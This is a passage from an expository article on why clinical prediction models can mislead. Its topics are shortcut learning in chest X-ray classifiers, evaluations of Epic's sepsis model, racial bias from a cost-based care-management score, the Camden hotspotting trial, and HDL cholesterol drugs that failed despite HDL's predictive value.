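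Within each hospital system, where knowing the hospital is no help, the pneumonia model's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The Indiana result was in line with these figures, and the 0.931 was the outlier. The model did no worse in Indiana than models trained on only one of the two systems, which scored 0.725 and 0.756 there. The Indiana data contained just 39 images with pneumonia, though, so all three Indiana AUCs are uncertain.

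To isolate the cause, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients and controlled how common pneumonia was at each hospital. With equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the two hospitals it was trained on. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model scored higher on those two hospitals but not in Indiana. The networks could also recognise which department within Mount Sinai an image came from. The department is closer to a sign of care, because someone has already decided whether a patient on a ward is ill enough to be there.

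COVID-19 detectors were an extreme case of this problem. In 2020 several groups announced models that could recognise the disease on a chest X-ray, but they had trained them on positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model from 408 positive images, collected from scientific publications and websites, and a large set of negative images from the NIH. It did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Simpler models had the same problem.

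DeGrave and colleagues mapped the image areas that most affected the predictions. These areas sometimes included the lungs, but they also included the edges of the image and the small letters marking the patient's left or right side, which had a different style in each source. When the researchers swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the negative image and fell for the positive one, by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy that the predictions depended on the letters, because the swap changed nothing about the patient.

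The COVID-19 models had learned some real signs of disease as well as shortcuts. When the researchers used a second network to turn negative images into convincing positive ones, it also made the lungs cloudier, as the disease does. But the models could reach the same score more easily by using shortcuts in the training data, and the researchers concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the performance.

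### What a test at another hospital misses

Testing a model at another hospital exposes shortcuts that differ between hospitals, such as relying on the style of the letters on an X-ray or on a large difference in pneumonia rates. It also exposes weaknesses unrelated to shortcuts. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first Epic model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several diseases.

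But such a test can't reveal a shortcut that works in every hospital. Doctors everywhere put chest drains into patients with collapsed lungs and order blood cultures when they suspect sepsis. The program that detects only drains would pass the test in any hospital where doctors use drains as they do in the training data, but it would still miss patients whose collapsed lungs hadn't been treated.

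DeGrave and colleagues found shared shortcuts in their own data. The patient's position differed between positive and negative images in both the American and Spanish collections, so a model could use it in either. Networks could also recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam equally well in both. If more men than women had COVID-19 in each place, for example, a model could gain accuracy in both collections by recognising men. Some of the performance that models kept on the Spanish images may therefore also have come from shortcuts.

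Careful data collection can remove some of these shortcuts in advance. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each look for one shortcut. They could separate positive from negative images by sharpness and contrast in a popular COVID-19 collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated. Such tests only rule out the shortcuts that somebody thought to look for.

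### Epic's second version

The results from 2021 and 2024 apply to the first version of Epic's model, which Epic has since replaced, although more than 100 health care organisations were still using it in August 2025. The second version, from 2022, combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version.

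The updated model did much better in the largest evaluation so far. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, including Michigan. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. The alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of these orders.

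This answers the main criticism from 2024. It also shows why measuring performance before treatment is more informative than reading a list of inputs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new model's inputs still include medications and procedures, so someone reading only the list might well expect the old problem to persist.

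One possible objection is that all four health systems were already using the new model's alerts. An alert might have led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, both of which were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alerts could have helped make the model's predictions come true. However, Wong and colleagues found that sepsis was no more common than before, and two studies in which doctors never saw the scores found similar results. Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in the northeastern United States and found an AUC of 0.89 with the definition they had trained it on.

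Dutta and colleagues also repeated the pre-treatment test. Discarding predictions made after a blood culture or antibiotics made little or no difference with any of their three definitions of sepsis, and they report no significant loss of performance. But with their main definition, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test. This fall is hard to interpret because the model's precision rose at the same time. Precision may have risen because the restriction changed the mix of patients as well as the timing.

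The AUC of 0.89 also overstates how well the model performs, for a reason similar to the one involving the two hospitals in the pneumonia study. About two thirds of the encounters involved people who went home from the emergency department. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and they are mostly easy to tell apart from seriously ill patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

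Most alerts are still false. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases in the four-system study, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a basic blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the alerts there would catch about 42% of the total rather than 60%.

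The model's measured performance also depends on whether researchers evaluate it by patient or by prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did both with the same 31,951 hospital stays, again without showing doctors the scores. Using each patient's highest score gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. They then tested hour by hour how well the latest scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. This gave an average AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for too many alerts, the AUC dropped to 0.53.

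Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level method is biased in the model's favour. For patients with sepsis, it uses scores chosen by looking back from the time of onset, which nobody knows in advance, and it leaves out false alerts earlier in their stays. But their hour-by-hour result is lower than those of other studies. The four-system study reported 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over a 12-hour horizon, and Dutta and colleagues reported 0.84 over eight hours. Those hospitals had trained the model on their own patients, while Tuttle and colleagues used the version Epic supplies. Their comparison within each hour of the stay may also be stricter. Most sepsis begins soon after arrival, so a model compared across all hours can look more accurate simply by giving new arrivals higher scores.

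For a doctor who receives repeated alerts, the score's performance will be closer to the hour-by-hour figure. A team that uses the score once, to list patients to watch, may find it more useful. Wong and colleagues estimate that such a team would have to assess between four and eight patients for each one who develops sepsis during the stay.

The main definition of sepsis in all these studies requires doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics at some point, a limitation that no choice of time window can fix. If nobody ever recognises a patient's sepsis, that patient counts as healthy and a correct alert counts as false. The pre-treatment test can show that a model detects sepsis earlier than doctors do, but only in patients whose sepsis the doctors eventually recognised.

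### Whether alerts help patients

An alert that comes before treatment can still be useless, for instance if doctors ignore it or would have acted just as well an hour later without it. AUC doesn't measure an alert's benefit. Wong and colleagues didn't design their 2026 study to measure deaths, and the two silent studies couldn't have measured the alerts' effect on deaths because nobody acted on the scores.

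Dutta and colleagues write that relatively few of the thousands of published sepsis models have shown any effect on care. For Epic's model, they cite only one study that suggests better outcomes. In it, Cull and colleagues (2023) compared patients before and after a hospital system introduced alerts from the model's first version, and found 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis. Epic has also cited a study of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. But Kamran and colleagues cite work by Burgin and colleagues, who found that patients with sepsis received antibiotics no sooner when their hospital used the model.

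Dutta and colleagues consider the 44% figure highly open to bias. It relied on billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and a campaign against sepsis makes staff more likely to record mild cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 cases of sepsis a year and 20 of the patients die. After it introduces alerts, staff also record 40 mild cases that they would previously have recorded as ordinary infections, and one of these patients dies, as would have happened anyway. The death rate falls from 20% to 15%, and the odds of death fall by about 30%, even though the alerts have saved nobody.

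Randomised trials are a better way to find out, and they are feasible. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran one in an emergency department and reported that a warning system that notified pharmacists as well as doctors got antibiotics to patients sooner. A trial can measure an effect on survival by counting deaths among all the patients it randomised, whether or not anyone recorded that they had sepsis, so that the extra mild cases don't distort the result.

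## Care-management programmes: cost, need and benefit

A place in a care-management programme can include months of a nurse's time, extra appointments and help coordinating the patient's doctors, so health systems have to ration places. Many American health systems do this with a commercial risk score. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people a year.

A health system would get the most out of its care-management programme by giving places to the patients who would benefit most. Its records don't show who those patients are, so it assumes they are the ones with the greatest need, and the developers of the scores used to select patients usually measure need by what a patient's care will cost. Either assumption can be wrong even when the score predicts cost accurately.

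### Cost in place of need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used scores at a large academic hospital, using records for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

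Total spending was a proxy label for need, and in some ways a reasonable one. Sicker people generally need and receive more care, insurers already record every payment, and the programme aimed partly to save money. Predicting cost was also standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the score with actual costs, the label it was trained to predict, would have found little wrong with it.

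Obermeyer and colleagues also checked the scores against health by counting each patient's active chronic conditions in medical records and comparing Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. This count may understate the gap, because Black patients made fewer outpatient visits and so had fewer chances to be diagnosed. Laboratory tests and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

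The explanation was how much care patients received. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than care for White patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including difficulty getting to appointments because of transport, jobs and childcare, discrimination, and mistrust of the health system. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

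Suppose each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year to treat fully. Patients in one group get all the care they need, while patients in another get 80% of it. A patient in the first group with four conditions costs $8,000, and so does a patient in the second with five. A model that predicts cost perfectly will give these two patients the same score. More records or a larger model would only bring both predictions closer to $8,000.

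A comparison of average scores wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Black patients at the hospital scored slightly higher on average than White patients (the 52nd percentile against the 50th), and their care cost more overall. But they were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2, and their scores didn't reflect the full difference in health.

### Changing the label

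Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. To measure how far this was from a selection based on health, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share rose to 46.5%. A better model wouldn't necessarily reach that share, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which a model would have to predict.

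The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. They tested each model on patients they had held back from training. The middle three columns below show how much of each total belonged to the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

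| Label used in training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

For each label, the model trained on it was the most accurate, but the other models were not far behind. Yet the Black share of the top group was almost twice as high with the model trained on chronic conditions as with the one trained on total costs. A developer who compared only the models' accuracy might have missed this difference.

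Doctors reviewed the referred patients and could have corrected for the score's errors, but they reduced the disparity only slightly. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace the label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, keeping the model's structure and inputs. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health and the measure of bias was a count of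 health conditions. But the developer still removed most of this disparity without a new kind of model.

### Responses from regulators and researchers

On the day the study appeared in print, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group about its product Impact Pro, the algorithm in question. They called on the company to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study's claims, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* quotes the company's response that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do".

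That was true, and it would be a good defence if an insurer were using the score to set a budget, as with the pneumonia model. But the hospital was using it to decide who should get extra help, and a low predicted cost could mean that a patient was already getting too little care.

More recent work tries to catch unsuitable labels before anyone deploys a model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method called AEquity on the same choice between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. The paper reports that 1,024 patient records balanced by race, or 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the label that minimised the bias. An early check could therefore require few records, but developers still have to think of a better label and have the data to build it.

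*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the cost label would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. That seems right if the check compares cost only with the use of care. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the score with blood tests and diagnoses, and a hospital with similar records could do the same.

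### Need in place of benefit

Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding the patients who would gain most from a care-management programme is a causal problem, which health systems turn into a prediction problem by assuming that the neediest patients gain most. A hospital would still rely on this assumption if a developer fixed the label completely and ranked patients perfectly by how ill they are.

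If the bad outcome is readmission to hospital, a risk score trained on patients outside the programme estimates E[Y(0) | X = x], the risk without the programme. The benefit is how much lower the risk is with the programme, E[Y(0) | X = x] − E[Y(1) | X = x], and the assumption is that this reduction is largest for the patients at highest risk. It could well be, since a patient who is often in hospital has more admissions to prevent. But the patients at highest risk may also have problems that a visiting nurse can't do much about.

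Even predicting avoidable costs doesn't show who would benefit most from a programme. Obermeyer and colleagues consider this label promising because care-management programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, while often increasing spending on primary care. But the label measures what emergencies cost under usual care, and a particular programme may prevent few of them. Ranking people by estimated benefit, which researchers have tried with financial aid reminders to students, requires evidence about what happens with and without the help.

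The best-known test of a programme for very high-need patients took place in Camden, New Jersey, one of the poorest cities in the United States. The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers used daily hospital data to find people with repeated admissions, an approach called hotspotting. The trial tested whether patients with very great needs benefited from such a programme, as the assumption behind the commercial score implies they should. It didn't test the score itself, because the Coalition didn't use that score or any other prediction of cost to find patients.

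Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 hospital patients to the Coalition's programme or to usual care. Each patient had been in hospital at least once in the previous six months and had at least two chronic conditions and at least two further difficulties, such as homelessness, drug use or a mental health condition. People who met these criteria were less than 0.5% of Camden's population but accounted for 11% of its hospital spending. After patients in the programme went home, nurses, social workers and community health workers visited them, went with them to appointments, and helped them manage their medicines and apply for benefits. These patients received an average of 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls, and half stayed in the programme for at least 92 days.

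Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of the patients in the programme had been readmitted, compared with 61.7% of the control group. After adjustment for age, earlier admissions and other characteristics, the readmission rate was 0.8 percentage points higher in the programme group (95% confidence interval −6.0 to 7.6). The programme also had no detectable effect on the number of readmissions, days in hospital, hospital charges or deaths.

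Results for patients with different numbers of past admissions bear more directly on the assumption. Among those with two admissions in the previous year, 52.1% of the control group and 52.6% of the programme group returned to hospital. Among those with three or more, the figures were 68.8% and 69.8%. The patients with more admissions were at much higher risk, but there was no sign that they benefited more from the programme. The trial was too small to settle this, because the confidence intervals for both groups extend about 10 points either way.

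The overall result also does not rule out a small benefit. The confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than about 6 percentage points, but a reduction of 3 or 4 could still be worth having. In other randomised trials, programmes for patients leaving hospital cut readmissions by 15% to 45% among older Americans on Medicare. The patients in Camden had used hospitals nearly twice as much as those in most of the successful trials. This fits the idea that the neediest patients may gain less, although the programmes and patients also differed in other ways.

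A health system might still prefer to help the sickest patients first because it considers this fair, even if others would benefit more. Need would then be the right thing to predict. But giving the sickest patients priority would help them only if the programme worked for them.

### Why admissions fell anyway

Before the trial, the programme had a reputation for large savings. Straight Talk on Evidence (2020) cites press accounts that described the savings as "revolutionary" and "almost certain", based on comparisons of patients' hospital use before and after they joined. Finkelstein and colleagues made the same comparison for their programme group. The probability of an admission fell by 38 percentage points from the six months before enrolment to the six months after. But it fell by about as much in the control group.

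The cause was regression to the mean. When people are selected because a measurement is unusually high, their later measurements tend to be closer to their average. In an invented example, 200 out of 1,000 people with chronic illnesses have a 60% chance of a hospital admission in any six months, and the other 800 have a 20% chance. These chances never change. A programme enrols everyone who had an admission in the past six months, about 120 people from the high-risk group and 160 from the low-risk group. In the following six months, about 72 of the 120 and 32 of the 160 go into hospital again. The proportion with an admission falls from 100% to 37% even if the programme does nothing.

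In Camden, the entry rules largely determined the size of the fall. Every patient needed an admission in the six months before the one at which they enrolled, so the proportion with a recent admission started at about 100%. Afterwards, 62% returned to hospital, a drop of 38 points. Finkelstein and colleagues also used the period from 12 to 18 months before the programme as a baseline. From that baseline, the probability of an admission rose by 29 points, so the same comparison would have made the programme look harmful.

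Besides chance, changes in patients' health played a part. In the invented example, 37% of the selected people would also have had an admission in any earlier six-month period. In Camden, the proportion was about 33% in the earlier period and 62% after the programme began, so many patients had probably become more seriously ill in between. J-PAL's *Health Care Hotspotting in the United States*, a summary by the research network that helped organise the trial, explains that programmes often enrol patients while their illnesses are flaring up. Many then go back to using less care without special help. A control group selected in the same way has the same flare-ups and recoveries, so comparing the two groups removes the effect of these changes.

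### The Coalition's reply and later analyses

The Coalition had agreed to the trial and accepted its result, but its leaders disputed some interpretations of it. In *Disappointing Randomized Controlled Trial Results Show A Way Forward On Complex Care*, the Coalition's chief executive, Noonan (2020), argued that readmissions are too narrow a measure of success for work that involves building relationships and helping people find housing. The argument has some merit, since the trial found that the programme increased the share of patients receiving food assistance by 4.6 percentage points, and it didn't measure whether patients felt better or trusted their doctors more. But reducing hospital use was one of the programme's main aims, and the researchers had chosen the outcomes in advance in consultation with Jeffrey Brenner, then the Coalition's director.

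Noonan also argued that local services limit what coordination can achieve. Brenner told the New York Times much the same thing: "We're coordinating to nowhere, essentially." Staff had struggled to find care for patients with addictions, mental illness or nowhere to live.

Another possibility was that the idea was sound but the Coalition hadn't carried it out well enough. It had aimed to visit patients at home within five days and get them to a doctor within seven, but managed both for only 28%. *The Camden Coalition Care Management Program Improved Intermediate Care Coordination* (Finkelstein, Cantor and colleagues, 2024) investigated this using insurance records for the 561 trial patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. In the control group, 27.1% saw a doctor or other provider outside hospital within 14 days. The programme raised this by 15.3 percentage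 points, and it still had an effect a year later. But it didn't reduce emergency department visits, and there was no clear fall in readmissions among these patients either.

The researchers conclude that coordination alone, even done well, isn't enough for such patients. Their conclusion is more convincing than a guess based on the original trial, because the programme achieved one of its main intermediate goals. This doesn't entirely rule out poor delivery, since more than half of the patients in the programme still had no visit within 14 days. But the increase in visits was about as large as in other programmes that experts had considered successful at connecting patients with care.

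The Coalition's own researchers looked for patients who might have benefited. In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) used information collected before randomisation to train a model to predict who would engage with the programme. They then used the model to pick out similar patients in both groups of the trial. Comparing people who took part a lot with people who took part a little would have been misleading, because homelessness or a relapse into drug use, for example, can both keep somebody away from the programme and put them in hospital.

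Among the 156 patients most likely to engage, 53.2% of those in the programme returned to hospital within 180 days, compared with 66.2% of the controls. This difference wasn't statistically significant (adjusted odds ratio 0.57, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 1.15). Readmission rates within 30 and 90 days were significantly lower, as was the average number of readmissions within 180 days.

These results are promising but weak. Yang and colleagues looked at several outcomes and many subsets of patients, and the statistically significant results were only just significant. They also trained the model only on patients in the programme. If it fitted those patients too closely, it would have sorted them more accurately than the controls, making the two groups less comparable. They used cross-validation to limit this problem.

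If the effect is real, a patient's risk of readmission can be a poor guide to how much the programme helps. Without the programme, 66% of the patients most likely to engage returned to hospital, only slightly more than the 62% of all control patients. A score that predicted readmission could therefore have done little to identify them, although they may have been the patients the programme helped. They were more likely than other patients to have lung or kidney disease but less likely to be homeless, and none had been arrested recently.

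The Camden Coalition's *Randomized controlled trial* page reports that patients with unstable housing, recent contact with the criminal justice system or behavioural health needs were among the least likely to engage, so the organisation has since worked to connect them more quickly with permanent housing, legal services, and addiction and mental health treatment. Finkelstein and colleagues recommend randomised trials of programmes that add this kind of support. Such a trial might find that these patients, who seemed to gain little from coordination, gain the most from housing. The ranking of patients by benefit would then change, even though their needs and any score measuring those needs stayed the same.

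## HDL cholesterol: a good predictor that failed as a treatment target

A doctor who sees a high risk score may want to lower it by changing one of its inputs. Calculators for the risk of heart attack and stroke typically use age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. Drugs can change some of these, including the amount of cholesterol in the blood. Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particle, including low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). People with more LDL cholesterol have more heart attacks, and people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer.

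HDL cholesterol is about as strongly associated with heart attacks as LDL cholesterol, but in the opposite direction. *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012) used data on more than 25,000 people from four long-term studies. It estimated that each extra standard deviation of HDL was associated with 38% lower odds of a heart attack (odds ratio 0.62), and each extra standard deviation of LDL with 54% higher odds. NEJM Clinician notes that low HDL still predicts coronary events in patients whose LDL is already low because they take statins. A risk calculator that includes HDL therefore predicts better than one that leaves it out.

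The association has at least two possible explanations. HDL particles can pick up cholesterol from artery walls and carry it to the liver, so more HDL might mean less cholesterol in the arteries. But low HDL also tends to go with smoking, obesity, diabetes and high triglycerides (another blood fat), and these may cause the heart attacks instead. A risk score works equally well in either case, but a drug that raises HDL will prevent heart attacks only if the first explanation is at least partly right.

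### The torcetrapib trial

Pfizer developed torcetrapib to block CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL and into other particles. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) reported ILLUMINATE, the company's randomised trial of the drug, in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*. The 15,067 patients were aged between 45 and 75 and had either cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. All took atorvastatin, a statin, to lower their LDL, and half also took torcetrapib. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the new drug.

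The plan was to follow the patients for about four and a half years. On 1 December 2006, the board monitoring their safety counted 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the other, according to Pink Sheet (2006), and Pfizer stopped developing the drug. Half of the patients had been in the trial for less than 550 days. The final figures come from American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010):

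| | Torcetrapib and atorvastatin | Atorvastatin alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7,533 | 7,534 |
| Change in HDL cholesterol after a year (mg/dL) | +34.2 | +0.5 |
| Change in LDL cholesterol after a year (mg/dL) | −21.5 | +0.9 |
| Change in systolic blood pressure after a year (mm Hg) | +5.4 | +0.9 |
| Major cardiovascular event | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Death from any cause | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 49 | 35 |
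| Deaths from other causes | 40 | 20 |

The drug raised HDL by 72%, but the rate of cardiovascular events rose by 25% (95% confidence interval 9% to 44%) and the death rate by 58% (14% to 119%).

In the data that Voight and colleagues collected, an extra 15 mg/dL of HDL is associated with an odds ratio of 0.70 for a heart attack. The two groups in the trial ended up differing by about 34 mg/dL, or 2.25 times that amount. If raising HDL reduced risk by as much as this association predicts, torcetrapib would have multiplied the odds by 0.70^2.25, or about 0.45, and cut the event rate from 5.0% to about 2.3%. The fall in LDL should have lowered the rate further. This calculation is crude, because the trial also counted strokes and hospital stays for unstable angina, and few people naturally differ by so much HDL. But the event rate rose with torcetrapib, so the prediction was wrong about the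 direction of the effect as well as its size.

The trial tested a drug that did several things at once, so its result does not show that raising HDL is itself useless or harmful. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, and it lowered potassium. In the notation of the first section, the trial estimated the effect of do(torcetrapib), while the question was about do(HDL = higher). Doctors cannot set HDL directly and can only change it with a drug or some other means, each of which has its own side effects.

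Analyses of the trial data haven't settled which of torcetrapib's effects caused the harm. Patients on the drug whose blood pressure rose by 2.5 mm Hg or less died more often than those with a bigger rise (1.5% against 0.9%), even though raised blood pressure was the obvious explanation. Deaths were also more common among those with larger falls in potassium. These comparisons aren't randomised, so patients who responded differently to the drug may also have differed in other ways. Barter, Rye and colleagues (2012), in *Relationship between atorvastatin dose and the harm caused by torcetrapib*, later found the harm only in patients taking 10 mg of atorvastatin, which is also puzzling. The original trial report describes the mechanism as unknown and doesn't rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

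The review *High-Density Lipoprotein* accepts that the drug had a side effect on blood pressure, since it also raised blood pressure in rats, which don't have CETP. But it argues that side effects are unlikely to have hidden a real benefit from HDL, because they would have had to raise mortality by about 125% to cancel the expected benefits of the cholesterol changes and still leave patients worse off. This estimate is rough, partly because it treats the 25% increase in cardiovascular events as an increase in deaths. It also assumes that the benefit from HDL would be a 75% fall in mortality. The argument makes a benefit that large implausible, but side effects could easily have hidden a small one.

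### Inherited variants as a natural experiment

Voight and colleagues looked for people whose HDL had been higher since birth for a reason unrelated to how they lived. Their method, Mendelian randomisation, relies on the fact that a parent has two copies of most genes and passes on one at random. If only one of the copies raises HDL, the children who inherit it are a little like the treatment group of a trial. Smoking or a poor diet later in life can't change which copy they inherited.

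The researchers used a variant of the gene for endothelial lipase, an enzyme that affects HDL. About 2.6% of people carry it, and their HDL is 0.14 mmol/L (about 5 mg/dL) higher, or 0.29 of a standard deviation. Carriers and non-carriers had similar LDL, triglycerides, blood pressure, body mass index and rates of diabetes. If the association between HDL and heart attacks were entirely causal, the odds ratio for carriers should be 0.62^0.29 = 0.87, or 13% lower odds.

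They then compared carriers with non-carriers among 20,913 people who had had a heart attack and 95,407 who had not. The odds ratio was 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.11. The study was large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting the expected 13% reduction. To express the result per standard deviation of HDL, we can divide the variant's effect on heart attacks by its effect on HDL:

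ln(0.99) / 0.29 ≈ −0.035, which is an odds ratio of about 0.97

The risk model's figure for the same difference in HDL was 0.62.

*Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* (Brody, Sitlani and colleagues, 2025) lists three assumptions behind this method. The variant must affect the exposure (here, HDL), nothing may confound the variant's relationship with the disease, and the variant must affect the disease only through the exposure. The data can confirm the first. Ancestry could violate the second if a variant were more common in a population with more heart disease, and Voight and colleagues adjusted for ancestry when they compared people with and without heart attacks.

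The third assumption is the hardest to defend, because many genes affect several blood fats. Of 15 variants known to raise HDL, six were associated with fewer heart attacks, but all six also changed LDL or triglycerides. One of them was in the gene for CETP, the protein that torcetrapib blocks. It was associated with a 4% lower risk of heart attack but also with lower LDL, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

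For this reason the researchers also built a score from 14 common variants that affected HDL but had no apparent effect on LDL or triglycerides. The odds ratio per standard deviation increase in HDL from these variants was 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26). For a score of 13 variants that affected only LDL, the odds ratio per standard deviation increase in LDL was 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69). The method could therefore detect an effect in this kind of data, which makes the HDL result more informative.

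The genetic evidence is still compatible with a modest benefit, since the confidence interval for the HDL score extends down to 0.68. The single variant also raises HDL in only one way. Voight and colleagues conclude only that "some genetic mechanisms" that raise HDL do not seem to reduce heart attacks, so nobody can assume that a drug will do so merely because it raises HDL.

### Other HDL drugs, and the contrast with LDL

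Dalcetrapib, a weaker CETP blocker, provided a cleaner test than torcetrapib. According to *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies*, it raised HDL by 31% to 40% without changing LDL, but it didn't reduce cardiovascular events. It also didn't raise blood pressure, so torcetrapib's best-known side effect can't explain the failure. Niacin, a vitamin, also raises HDL in large doses. *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* reports that two trials, AIM-HIGH and HPS2-THRIVE, added it to statins and found no reduction in deaths. The AEGIS-II trial, published in 2024, took a more direct approach by infusing the main protein of HDL into the blood of patients who had just had a heart attack. It found no significant reduction in cardiovascular events over 90 days.

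One CETP blocker, anacetrapib, did significantly reduce major coronary events over a median of 4.1 years in REVEAL, a trial of 30,449 patients. But an earlier trial had found that anacetrapib lowers LDL by 40% as well as more than doubling HDL. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* attributes the benefit to a fall in apolipoprotein B, a protein found on LDL and related particles but not on HDL.

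The newest drug of this type, obicetrapib, also raises HDL, but NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026) is developing it to lower LDL. Its main outcome trial, PREVAIL, has randomised more than 9,500 patients. MarketBeat's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy as PREVAIL Interim Nears* reports that the safety board should review interim results in early 2027. A good result wouldn't show that HDL is a useful treatment target, because the drug also lowers LDL, by more than 40% according to the company, and that could explain the benefit.

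For LDL, three kinds of evidence agree. Higher LDL predicts heart attacks, people who inherit higher LDL have more of them, and LDL-lowering drugs have reduced them in randomised trials. The drugs work in different ways and have different side effects, so something other than LDL is unlikely to explain all the successes. For HDL, only the predictive evidence is strong. HDL should stay in risk calculators, but nobody has shown that raising its concentration prevents heart attacks.

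HDL particles may still do something useful, but the amount of cholesterol in them may be a poor measure of how well they work. Some researchers have therefore measured how readily a patient's HDL removes cholesterol from cells, and found that it does so less readily in people with coronary disease. Voight and colleagues point out that this is another association, which needs the same kind of causal test.

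### What a model's explanation describes

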